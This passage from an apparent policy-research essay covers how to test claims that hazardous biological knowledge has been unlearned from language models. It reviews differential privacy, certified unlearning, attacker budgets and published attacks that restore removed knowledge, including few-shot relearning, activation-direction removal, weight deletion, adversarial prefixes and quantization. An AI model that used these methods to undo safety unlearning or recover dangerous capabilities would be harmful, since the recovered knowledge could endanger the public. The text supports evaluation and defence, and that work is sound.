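Narayanan and Felten mention one kind of guarantee that needs no assumptions about the attacker. Differential privacy is a property of the procedure *M* that turns a dataset *D* into something to publish, such as a statistic or a trained model. The procedure must be partly random, which usually means that it adds noise. Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, give the standard definition. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible outputs:

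Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The parameter ε limits how much changing one record can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0.1, the probability can rise by about 10%, and if ε is 1, it can almost triple. A second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for cases where this limit fails.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. One patient can change the count by at most 1, so the hospital satisfies the definition with δ = 0 if it adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the published count is off by 2 on average, which matters little if the true count is 3,000.

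The reason that this works against any attacker follows from Bayes' rule. Take δ = 0 and an attacker who wants to know whether the data was *D*, which includes a certain patient's record, or *D′*, which has someone else's in its place. After seeing the output *s*, the attacker's odds are:

odds after = odds before · Pr[*M*(*D*) = *s*] / Pr[*M*(*D′*) = *s*] ≤ odds before · e^ε

The attacker's odds before seeing the output already reflect everything they know, so the limit on how much the output can multiply those odds is the same for a neighbour as for an intelligence agency. With ε = 0.5, someone who was 10% sure that the patient's record was in the data can become at most about 15.5% sure. More computing power doesn't raise the limit, because any further analysis can only use the same output.

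### Knowledge in a thousand documents

For a language model, a record would be a training document. If a dangerous fact appeared in only one document, training with a small ε would ensure that the model was barely more likely to output it than if the developer had left the document out. Most hazardous knowledge is spread across many papers, textbooks and web pages, so the developer needs a guarantee about all of them together.

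One can derive such a guarantee by replacing the *k* hazardous documents with harmless ones, one at a time, and applying the definition at each step. Call the original dataset *D*₀ and the dataset after *k* replacements *D*ₖ. With δ = 0:

Pr[*M*(*D*₀) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[*M*(*D*ₖ) ∈ *S*]

The bound for a group of *k* documents is therefore *k*ε instead of ε. If δ is above zero, it also grows with *k*. The table shows the effect for ε = 0.1, a strict setting for one document.

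| Hazardous documents | *k*ε | How many times more likely an output may become |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 10 | about 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 3 × 10⁴³ |

Suppose a model trained without these documents would produce a certain dangerous procedure once in a million attempts. With a hundred documents, the guarantee still allows the real model to produce it in up to 2.2% of attempts. With a thousand, it allows any rate up to 100%. The guarantee then no longer rules out recovering the knowledge, though that doesn't mean anyone can recover it.

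The developer could reduce ε from 1 to 0.001, which would bring the factor for a thousand documents back down to 2.7. But differential privacy protects every group of a thousand documents equally, so the model would also learn hardly anything specific from the only thousand documents on a rare disease or an obscure programming language. Hospitals can accept this limit because they want to publish facts about populations and hide facts about individuals. Differential privacy doesn't help a developer who wants to remove one specialised subject and keep another, because it restricts what the model learns about both.

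### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proof that the result satisfies an inequality like the one for differential privacy:

Pr[unlearned model ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model ∈ *S*] + δ

The same must hold when the two models are swapped. Since the comparison covers the whole forget set at once, the developer doesn't have to multiply ε by the number of documents. But the developer must prove a limit on how far apart the two models can be, and add enough noise to hide the difference.

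Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) review how researchers have tried to obtain such proofs in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*. Much of the earlier work assumes that the training problem is convex, meaning roughly that its error surface is a single bowl with one lowest point. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. Later methods drop it, but usually require the error to change smoothly or the training steps to stay within known limits. A recent method avoids the smoothness condition by fine-tuning on the retain set while limiting the size of each update and adding noise. However, the model can become noticeably worse as the number of weights grows, and developers have to retune several settings for each model and dataset.

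This is discouraging for language models with billions of weights. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues propose an alternative: first training a base model on data that already meets a privacy standard, and then fine-tuning it on the original data. When someone asks to be forgotten, the developer goes back to the base model and fine-tunes it again without that person's data. They tested this on tables and images, and the privacy standards they used protect individual records, not subjects such as virology.

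Even a perfect certificate would cover only the documents in the forget set, and it wouldn't stop Wu and colleagues' attack, which uses an older version of the model.

### Making a legal phrase exact

Recital 26 of the GDPR mentions "singling out" as a way of identifying someone. Cohen and Nissim tried to define that phrase precisely enough to prove theorems about it, rather than starting with a mathematical guarantee and asking whether it satisfied the GDPR.

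Their attacker sees the published data and produces a predicate, a description that each person either fits or doesn't. The predicate isolates someone if exactly one person in the original dataset fits it. The obvious requirement would be that no attacker can do this, but no data release could meet it. Take 365 people chosen at random and the predicate "born on 15 March". Ignoring leap years, the chance that exactly one of them fits is:

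365 · (1/365) · (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%

An attacker can isolate someone in a dataset without looking at the data. Cohen and Nissim therefore compare each attacker with a trivial one who sees nothing. If a description, or predicate, fits a random person with probability *w*, it isolates someone in a dataset of *n* people by luck with probability *n* · *w* · (1 − *w*)^(*n*−1). For a description that fits one person in a million, this is about 0.04% in a group of 365. An attacker who isolates people with such narrow descriptions much more often than that must have learned something from the published data. Cohen and Nissim call this predicate singling out.

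Under this definition, differential privacy prevents predicate singling out, but *k*-anonymity, which blurs or deletes details until every record looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others, does not. Suppose a table with many columns contains a group of five identical records, and their shared description is so detailed that almost nobody else in the population fits it. The attacker adds an unrelated condition that about one person in five meets, such as being born in the first six days of a month. The chance that exactly one of the five meets it is 5 · (1/5) · (4/5)⁴, or 41%. For larger groups, with the condition narrowed to match the group's size, the chance falls towards 37%, which is still far above the baseline for such a narrow description.

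European regulators had reached the opposite conclusion in the 2014 opinion that the EDPB now wants to replace. They stated that *k*-anonymity removes the risk of singling out and that differential privacy might not. Cohen and Nissim acknowledge that other definitions are possible, but they note that the regulators gave no mathematical analysis for their view.

The definition is deliberately weak. It assumes that the attacker has no outside information and that the people in the dataset are a random sample. A technique that fails even under these assumptions can hardly be safe in general. Passing doesn't rule out linkage or inference, and it doesn't guarantee safety across several releases, because two outputs that are each secure can together reveal a person's record.

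A removal standard could have the same form. For each item on the developer's list, and for each attack within a stated budget:

chance of recovery from the tested model ≤ e^ε · chance of recovery from a model that never learned the item + δ

This inequality is a proposal, not law or a published result. It needs the comparison on the right for the same reason Cohen and Nissim needed theirs. Anyone who has the dangerous documents can teach their contents to any model, so a test that counted every successful attack would fail a model that had never seen them. One attack that clearly beats the comparison refutes a claim. Nobody can run every possible attack, so a pass without a proof covers only the attacks the evaluator tried.

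### A rule for deciding

For hazardous knowledge, then, a worst-case test means trying the strongest attacks available without asking who would carry them out. This corresponds to the EDPB's simplified approach, and an evaluator can similarly start there and turn to named attackers only if necessary. The proposed rule has four steps:

1. Give the testers the full weights, the best known attacks and the best material that they can safely use.
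2. If no attack beats the comparison model by a meaningful margin, accept the claim of removal without naming attackers, and record the attacks and budgets.
3. If an attack succeeds and the weights are public or soon will be, reject the claim, unless the attack depends on something that no relevant entity is reasonably likely to obtain. In that case the claim must name the missing resource and say how long it is likely to stay out of reach.
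4. If an attack succeeds but the developer keeps the weights, assess named attackers, including employees and thieves as well as customers. If the claim holds only for people without the weights, call the result suppression.

A worst-case standard is reasonable when a false alarm does little harm. In data protection, the harm falls mainly on the company. With a model, it may also fall on researchers and security staff who lose a useful tool. The standard suits a short list of procedures that few people have a legitimate reason to know, especially if recovering them even once could cause many deaths. It is much less suitable for a broad capability such as finding software flaws, because defenders need it too. The developer then has to decide who may use the capability and test whether other people can gain access to it.

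The RMU model that regained most of its biology score after training on five harmless examples shows how the rule works. The attack needs no rare material and little money. If the weights are public, the claim fails at the third step, and the evaluator doesn't need to investigate terrorists' budgets or skills. If the developer offers only an API without fine-tuning, the same result doesn't settle whether customers could recover the knowledge by prompting or whether anyone is likely to steal the weights.

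## Deciding which attackers and resources to assume

If an attack restores the removed knowledge but the developer keeps the weights private, or the attack depends on something scarce, an evaluator has to decide who could carry it out. It is better to start with how the developer releases the model, which determines who can reach it, then work out what those people could add, such as training texts or expert help, and set the test budget last. This keeps the evaluator from choosing a convenient budget and then describing an attacker to fit it. The EDPB's draft guidelines also begin with the people who can get the data, but using this order for models is a proposal rather than a legal requirement.

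### What each kind of access makes possible

| Access | Who has it | Attacks it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Anyone with an account | Direct questions, rewording, jailbreaks |
| API with probabilities | Developers who pay for queries | The same attacks, automated, plus comparing how likely the model considers different answers |
| Fine-tuning service | Customers whom the provider accepts | Also relearning, on training data that the provider can inspect |
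| Open weights | Everyone, permanently | Also unlimited fine-tuning, editing activations, deleting chosen weights and compressing the model |
| Stolen weights | The thieves and anyone they share with | The same as with open weights, possibly with the help of older checkpoints and internal documents |

A chat user sees only text. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression sufficient against casual users, but not against someone who searches systematically for prompts that get around it. The provider can limit how many questions each account asks and close accounts that look suspicious.

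Seeing a model's output probabilities helps an attacker who already has some candidate answers. Suppose an unlearned model nearly always responds to a question with nonsense, but gives the correct answer a probability of 1.5% and each plausible wrong answer about 0.1%. A chat user will probably give up, while someone who sees the probabilities can pick out the correct answer at once. Providers can make this harder by showing probabilities only for the most likely tokens, or none at all.

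Customers of a fine-tuning service can make a model relearn removed knowledge without having its weights. The provider can check their training files for dangerous content but may still miss an attack. The five examples that restored most of an RMU model's biology score came from material that was meant to stay in the model, so a filter for hazardous text would probably have accepted them. An evaluator should therefore treat these customers as possible relearning attackers, even if the provider screens their data.

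Once a model's weights are open, the developer can no longer see what users do with it. According to NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, this makes misuse harder to monitor than with a web interface or an API. NTIA also says that a model's size matters for legal measures such as takedown requests, because large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A takedown request may restrain people who need a data centre, but it will do little about a model that runs on a laptop.

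Some attacks on open weights need no training data. People often compress a model by rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can undo unlearning. A weight of 2.301235 in the original model becomes 2.412567 after unlearning, but rounding to four bits turns both numbers into 2.2858. If this happens to enough weights, the compressed model behaves like the original, so someone who only wanted a smaller file could restore the knowledge by accident.

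RAND, a US research organisation, says that people who steal a model's weights gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" them. Thieves may also find the version of the model from before the unlearning. If a developer stores both versions on the same servers, unlearning gives little protection against theft, because a thief who can copy one can probably copy the other.

### What an attacker can bring

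People with the same access can have very different chances of success, most obviously because their skills differ. Restoring the knowledge takes experience with machine learning, while recognising a correct protocol and carrying it out takes laboratory experience. An evaluator should record these skills separately, since different people may supply them.

The training texts an attacker holds may matter more than the attacker's skill. In *Beyond Forgetting*, fine-tuning on a small number of examples from the forget set, or from other texts in the same field, restored the knowledge, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not. However, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, cite research in which training on unrelated tasks undid unlearning. An evaluator therefore can't assume that unrelated text is harmless without testing it on the model in question.

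Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who hold the forget set, because it is "assumed to be private". That assumption is plausible for one customer's personal records, but much less so for hazardous knowledge, where the forget set may consist of published research papers. The attacker may not know exactly which papers the developer used, but related ones may work just as well.

Computing power and time are partly interchangeable, because an attacker can rent more processors to finish sooner. But someone who has downloaded the weights can also wait for a better method without spending anything. When setting a test budget, the evaluator should therefore include the techniques they expect to appear before the claim's end date.

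Attackers may also know which unlearning method the developer used. Shankar and colleagues want evaluators to test against attackers who know the method and adapt to it. They compare the usual tests to checking that a lock is engaged without trying to pick it. It is safer to assume that the attacker knows the method, because methods are difficult to keep secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that a company can secure its weights because they are a file, but a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give away a technique.

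An attacker who has the model's original weights can reverse some kinds of unlearning without any training. In *Beyond Forgetting*, the attacker calculates the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations and removes that direction from the unlearned model. For a method closely related to RMU, this raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 26.8% to 62.8%, compared with 63.9% before unlearning. Such an attacker could use the original model instead, so the experiment is better evidence that the knowledge was suppressed than that the attack adds danger.

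Finally, an attacker's means should include AI agents, just as they include easily hired experts under the EDPB's draft. An agent can write the fine-tuning program, choose the settings and try again when an attempt fails. A test with unskilled people is realistic only if they can use the best agent available to the public.

### RAND's five levels

Security specialists have graded attackers for decades, and an evaluator can borrow from their schemes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) defines five levels of operational capacity, each describing the most resources an operation at that level could have.

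| Level | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person, several days | 1,000 dollars |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks | 10,000 dollars |
| 3. Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | 1 million dollars |
| 4. Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year | 10 million dollars |
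| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | 1 billion dollars |

Attackers at the higher levels also have existing infrastructure and, if they are states, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The report identifies 38 ways of attacking and estimates how feasible each would be for each kind of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

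The levels describe only the theft of weights, but they set a minimum for the resources that removal tests should assume. Suppose a developer keeps its weights private and argues that only a criminal syndicate or a state could steal them. Anyone who steals them would then have up to a million dollars, and possibly more, along with several months and a professional team. Testing removal against a thief with one processor and a few hours would be inconsistent with the developer's argument.

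RAND doesn't say which level a developer has to withstand. Its later report on algorithmic insights uses a framework of five matching levels, which RAND calls "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The choice of attacker still has to depend on the severity of the harm and on who could gain access.

### Scoring the attack instead of the attacker

Evaluators using the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smartcards, instead give points to an attack according to how hard it is. The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out the scoring rules, and the table shows the range of points for each factor.

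| Factor | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 point (under a week) | 19 points (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layperson) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical secrets) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) | 10 (difficult access) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several custom-made tools) |

An attack with fewer than 10 points requires Basic attack potential. The next categories are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more).

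The standard doesn't apply this scoring to AI models. If it did, a simple relearning attack on published weights might score 1 point for time and 3 for a proficient attacker. Even with 4 more for specialised equipment, the total would be 8, which is in the easiest category. If restoring the knowledge took experts in several fields three months with the same equipment, the score would be 22 (8 for expertise, 10 for time and 4 for equipment), which is rated High. Publishing the weights and the unlearning method sets to zero two factors that can together be worth 21 points. The remaining factors are time, expertise and equipment, all of which attackers can buy.

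For smartcards, evaluators score the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips and devices, sets out both scales in a presentation. The distinction is useful for open weights, where the first attack may take an expert months but repeating it may require only a download. Published weights also resemble smartcards in that, as GlobalPlatform notes, smartcards often can't receive updates, whereas connected devices get regular patches.

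The smartcard rules also cover a situation similar to an attacker having an older checkpoint of a model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has guidance on rating attacks that use "open samples" or "samples with known secrets". These are special copies of a product that make an attack easier to develop, so the rating has to reflect how hard it would be for a real attacker to get one. For a model, this depends on whether the developer ever released the version that existed before unlearning.

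A Common Criteria certificate specifies which attackers it covers. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish certification body, explains that one common level of evaluation establishes resistance to attackers with Basic potential. The evaluator doesn't consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more, but does report known weaknesses in the category between Basic and Moderate. A removal claim could similarly name the strongest attacker it covers and disclose which slightly stronger attacks are known to work.

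### The EU Code of Practice and developers' own frameworks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of AI models to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter agree to test them with state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning techniques that bring out what a model can really do. These may include better prompts, additional tools, more computing time and fine-tuning. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being assessed.

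Like the anonymity test, this rule bases the effort a test requires on the people who pose the risk. It covers dangerous capabilities in general, not claims of removal specifically, and it sets no budget in dollars or training steps. But if likely misusers can fine-tune a model, a developer that tests it only with prompts will have difficulty showing that its testing matched their abilities.

Developers' frameworks mostly define actors by how much they know about the weapon. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reached the "High" threshold in biology if it meaningfully helped novices create known threats. The framework defined novices as people with a basic technical background in the field. Its "Critical" threshold included helping experts develop dangerous new threats. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 distinguished people with a background such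 as an undergraduate science degree from state programmes with moderate resources.

These definitions describe who would benefit from the knowledge, but someone else may restore it. If the weights are public, a test for the novice scenario should therefore use expert attackers to restore the knowledge, then measure how much the restored model helps a novice.

### The budgets that unlearning papers assume

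Research on unlearning rarely uses any of these schemes. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) assumes an attacker who has the unlearned weights, at most 400 samples from the forget set, 150 training steps and one Nvidia L40S processor, but no earlier checkpoint. The paper calls these limits "conservative but realistic" and compares the attacker's computing power to that of a realistic API user. The comparison is odd because an API user doesn't have the weights.

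The next table compares this budget with three others. The costs are estimates for renting processors at an assumed 3 dollars an hour, and they leave out the attacker's labour and the cost of finding data.

| Source | Training data | Amount of training | Older checkpoint | Estimated cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Up to 400 samples from the forget set | Up to 150 steps | No | 4 dollars |
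| *Beyond Forgetting* | 5 to 1,000 samples | 3 passes through the data | Yes | Up to 10 dollars |
| Xiao and colleagues | 80% of the forget set, about 490 short sentences for cybersecurity | 100 passes | Not used | Under 10 dollars |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Documents from the WMDP project | Up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens | Not used | 100 dollars |

The first estimate starts from Yan and colleagues' measurement of 7.7 seconds per unlearning step on four processors. If one processor takes four times as long, the attack lasts:

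150 steps × 7.7 seconds × 4 ≈ 77 minutes

The estimates for *Beyond Forgetting* and for Xiao and colleagues assume the same speed per token, and the second also assumes an average of 50 tokens per sentence. These three figures are probably too high, because ordinary fine-tuning is usually faster than unlearning. The figure for *Deep Ignorance* uses its reported 17 hours on two processors.

All four budgets are small. With the 1,000 dollars that RAND allows an amateur, someone could run about 39,000 of Yan and colleagues' steps, or 260 times their limit. An attacker would also try different settings and keep the best result. Fifty runs at 4 dollars each would cost 200 dollars. Xiao and colleagues partly account for this by using the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, after smoothing out short-term fluctuations.

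### Whether a legal factor justifies the limits

Cost, time and technology, three of the EDPB's objective factors, don't justify a limit of 150 steps. Another 150 steps cost only 4 dollars more, the attack takes little more than an hour, and anyone can rent the processors. The limit also leaves no room for the safety margin that the EDPB advises.

The best legal argument for a limit is about data, which counts as additional information. A limit of 400 relevant samples would be reasonable if nobody outside the developer could collect more, which might be true of unpublished laboratory measurements. For a subject with thousands of published papers, the developer would have to explain why an attacker would stop at 400.

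Excluding older checkpoints is easier to defend. It is reasonable if the developer never released one and protects its copies well, but not if the model is a modified version of one that is already public, because anyone can download the original.

Researchers have a good reason to fix a small budget, since it lets them compare methods on equal terms and run many experiments. Yan and colleagues also argue correctly that a method which fails under these limits is unlikely to withstand more. But the reverse doesn't follow, and their own results show how much the limit matters. In one experiment, they made a model unlearn the *Harry Potter* books and then retrained it on part of the text. A score for knowledge of the books, which had been 45.9 before unlearning, rose as follows:

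| Relearning steps | Knowledge score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 0.3 |
| 75 | 16.8 |
| 100 | 33.0 |

A tester who stopped after 50 steps would have found almost no recovery. The score was still rising steeply at the last measurement.

Xiao and colleagues offer a theory of why some unlearning takes longer to reverse. They divide a model's activations into directions, some of which vary a lot between texts and some only a little. In a simplified mathematical model of training, the share of the unlearning that an attacker reverses along one direction after *T* steps is approximately:

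recovery = 1 − exp(−*c* · σ² · *T*)

Here σ² is the variance along that direction and *c* is a constant. Solving for the number of steps needed to reverse 90% gives:

*T* = ln(10) / (*c* · σ²) ≈ 2.3 / (*c* · σ²)

Unlearning along a direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse. Xiao and colleagues therefore designed a method that concentrates the changes in low-variance directions, which they expect to remain effectively unrecovered under any bounded budget. But if 100 steps are enough for a high-variance direction, the formula gives 10,000 for one with a hundredth of the variance, and *Deep Ignorance* ran that many for about 100 dollars.

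The formula may understate how hard the attack is. Xiao and colleagues also argue that low-variance directions hold details specific to individual texts, so the training signals from different texts cancel each other out and more steps on related material may not help. Their experiments support the method within the budget they tested, but only a longer attack can show whether the resistance lasts.

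### Three attackers for an open-weight release

Suppose a developer unlearns a list of dangerous biological procedures from a language model with 7 billion weights and publishes the resulting model, but has never released the original. The attacker profiles below are illustrative, and their budgets come from RAND's levels 1, 3 and 5.

| | Curious individual | Funded group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
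| Money | 1,000 dollars | 1 million dollars | Up to 1 billion dollars |
| People | One person with an AI agent | Ten people, including hired specialists | Hundreds of specialists or more |
| Time | Several weeks of evenings | Several months | Years |
| Training data | Published papers and public datasets | The same, plus material written to order | The same, plus secret research |
| Knowledge of the method | Published descriptions | The same, plus advice from researchers | Possibly the developer's internal documents |
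| Older checkpoint | Only if someone leaks it | Perhaps from a bribed employee | Perhaps by theft |

The curious individual can do more than most unlearning papers assume. A thousand dollars pays for nearly ten runs of the heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. The cost grows roughly in proportion to model size, so the same money would buy only one run on a model with 70 billion weights. The individual's main difficulties are finding good training material and judging whether the restored model's answers are correct. An evaluator could represent this person with a tester who has 1,000 dollars for computing, access to any public text and a current AI agent.

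Computing is not a serious constraint for the funded group. The group could spend 200,000 dollars on training material, about what the WMDP datasets and questions cost, and still have 800,000 dollars left to pay for thousands of runs. A legal prohibition will hardly deter people planning mass murder, although it may deter the specialists they try to hire. To represent this group, testers need the best training material they can safely use, because a failed attack with poor material is weak evidence about what the group could do.

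A state programme could probably restore the knowledge too, but it may have no reason to. A state with its own weapons scientists can consult them or train its own model on secret research. A developer could reasonably exclude such a state from its claim because the model adds little to what the state already has, but would find it much harder to argue that the state couldn't restore the knowledge. A poorer state with few specialists might gain more from the model, and its resources may resemble those of the funded group.

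With open weights, these profiles aren't independent, because one attacker can publish the restored model for the rest. Hobbyists already publish versions of open models with the refusals removed. A state programme would probably keep its restored model secret, but a hobbyist or university researcher might share one out of curiosity or to prove a point. The minimum budget for testing an open-weight model should therefore match that of the most capable people likely to publish a restored model, even if the developer is only worried about novices.

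## Testing removal by retraining, tampering and prompting

Once the evaluator has settled on the attackers and their budget, the testers choose their attacks. Published evaluations mostly use four kinds: retraining the model, editing its activations or weights, compressing it, and prompting it. In the terms of the EDPB's 2024 opinion, attacks on the weights test for direct extraction, and prompts test for retrieval through queries. A successful attack counts against a removal claim only if it didn't teach the model the answer.

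### Relearning from a handful of examples

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, whose score on the WMDP biology questions had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9%. They also made two versions for comparison, one using negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from unwanted answers, and one trained to refuse hazardous questions. They took the answer letter with the highest probability as each model's answer, so that refusals couldn't mask remaining knowledge.

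| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set samples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding an adversarial prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

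The 62.4% that Feng and colleagues cite came from five samples of the forget set, not the retain set. Ten retain-set samples gave almost as high a result, and that is few enough that a provider's screening could still miss the attack. With 1,000 retain-set samples, all three versions recovered completely.

Under every attack in the table, the RMU model scored higher than the model trained only to refuse. Developers offer unlearning as a stronger assurance than refusal, but on this evidence RMU provided a weaker one. NPO resisted most of the attacks better, but it also reduced the model's general ability more, lowering its MMLU score by six percentage points, compared with one for RMU.

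### Relearning from public text

An attacker can also choose training text that is related to the missing knowledge without containing it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who has neither the original model nor the complete forget set. In one experiment, they made Llama 2 7B unlearn the *Harry Potter* books and then fine-tuned it on excerpts, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". Before the fine-tuning, the unlearned model answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. Afterwards, it answered "Hermione Granger" again.

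They repeated the attack with invented authors, leaving certain book titles out of the training text. After brief unlearning, the model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time, but longer unlearning made recovery harder. The success rate also fell after about 40 steps of relearning, so a tester who checks the model only at the end of a long run may miss an earlier recovery.

For hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same topics and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. They checked that these paragraphs didn't directly answer any test question. GPT-4 graded the models' replies to 70 WMDP questions, asked without the answer options, on a ten-point scale. One model had unlearned by gradient ascent, which reverses normal training so that the forget set becomes less probable. After retraining on the paragraphs,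 its average grade rose from 1.27 to 6.2. In a separate run with three unlearning methods, average grades rose from 1.0–1.7 to 5.1–5.2, compared with 5.9 before unlearning.

Public articles are free and anyone can find them, so in legal terms this attack is clearly a means reasonably likely to be used. It is less certain what the attack recovers, because the grades reflect how relevant another language model rated each reply, whereas the translated test requires a result that an attacker could act on.

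### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948, but suppose it had been founded in 1949. If unlearning really removes the date, the weights afterwards should be no different in any predictable way. Let *Y* be the correct answer, θ the weights after the original training and *U* the unlearning procedure. The information is gone if and only if:

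I(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, even someone with unlimited computing power can do no better than guess. The definition makes sense only for facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They take a set of unrelated facts that the model should have unlearned and split them at random into two groups, *T* and *V*. The attacker fine-tunes the model on *T* and then tests it on *V*. Because the facts in *T* give no clue to those in *V*, a high score on *V* means that the model still had the information. They express the result as a ratio:

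recovery rate = accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on *V* of the original model after the same retraining

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested RMU and two other unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. In each run, the model was retrained on 628 of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then tested on another 157. Three of the datasets covered things the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, academic questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. On these, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years when RMU was made so strong that the model scored only 25% on material it should have kept.

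A recovery rate of 88% doesn't mean that 88% of the knowledge survived, because some correct answers are guesses. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, the unlearned model recovers to 88% of that, or 61.6%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the unlearned model has regained (61.6 − 25) / (70 − 25), or about 81%, of the original's advantage over guessing.

The fourth dataset gave a different result. Deeb and Roger invented names with random birthdays and taught them to the model by fine-tuning before making it unlearn them. After they corrected a mistake in their first version, which listed some names more than once with different birthdays, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing would give at least 25%, so the attack found little, and these two methods seem to have removed most of the facts.

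This is good evidence that unlearning can sometimes remove information, but it may not help a developer who is worried about biological weapons. A model learns hazardous knowledge during its original training, and Deeb and Roger suspect that later fine-tuning makes shallower changes that are easier to reverse. Evaluations that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them may therefore make a method look more reliable than it is, though Deeb and Roger had only one such dataset.

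They also tested whether the attack could recover facts they knew were still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays while training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they unlearned the birthdays using only the second half, which left the knowledge in place but lowered the score to 35%. Retraining raised it to 83%.

The method has two main limits. It could miss facts that are each hidden in a different part of the network. And it needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't test whether a developer has removed a capability such as programming.

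### Editing activations and weights

Fine-tuning always gives the model new text to learn from. Testers can avoid this by changing the activations while the model runs or changing selected weights without training. If such an edit restores the knowledge, the weights must still have contained it.

Łucki and colleagues removed the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations at every layer, much as in the *Beyond Forgetting* experiment. The RMU model's score rose to 64.7%, slightly higher than before unlearning. They also developed a version of the attack that doesn't require the original model. Earlier researchers had removed a single direction from all layers and reached only 54.2%, so a tester who stopped with the simpler attack would have underestimated how much knowledge remained.

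In another test, they found and deleted weights that mattered for hazardous text but not for general questions. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its score to 54.0%, because those weights had been keeping the model from using knowledge it still had.

Reading the activations without changing them gave results consistent with removal, even though the edits show that the knowledge was still in the weights. When Łucki and colleagues tried to read the answers from the RMU model's intermediate layers, they reached only 31.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the model trained to refuse. Li and colleagues' probes had also found little in RMU models.

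Editing a model's activations can also appear to recover knowledge when it hasn't. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers used 32 questions to optimise changes to activations, then applied the changes to models trained on filtered data. The attack worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but it failed when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options. They suspect that the attack improved the models' guessing rather than uncovered any knowledge of biology.

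### Compressing the weights

Compression rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, and *QUAIL* (2026) explains when this cancels the changes made by unlearning. If the weights lie between *w*_min and *w*_max and each may take up *N* bits, the distance between neighbouring values is:

Δ = (*w*_max − *w*_min) / 2^*N*

Suppose the weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and unlearning has moved each of them by 0.01. With four bits, Δ is 0.125. A weight rounds to a different value only if the move took it across a rounding boundary, which happens with probability 0.01 / 0.125, or 8%. The other 92% round to the same values as in the original model. With eight bits, Δ is about 0.008, which is smaller than the move, so every weight still differs from the original after rounding.

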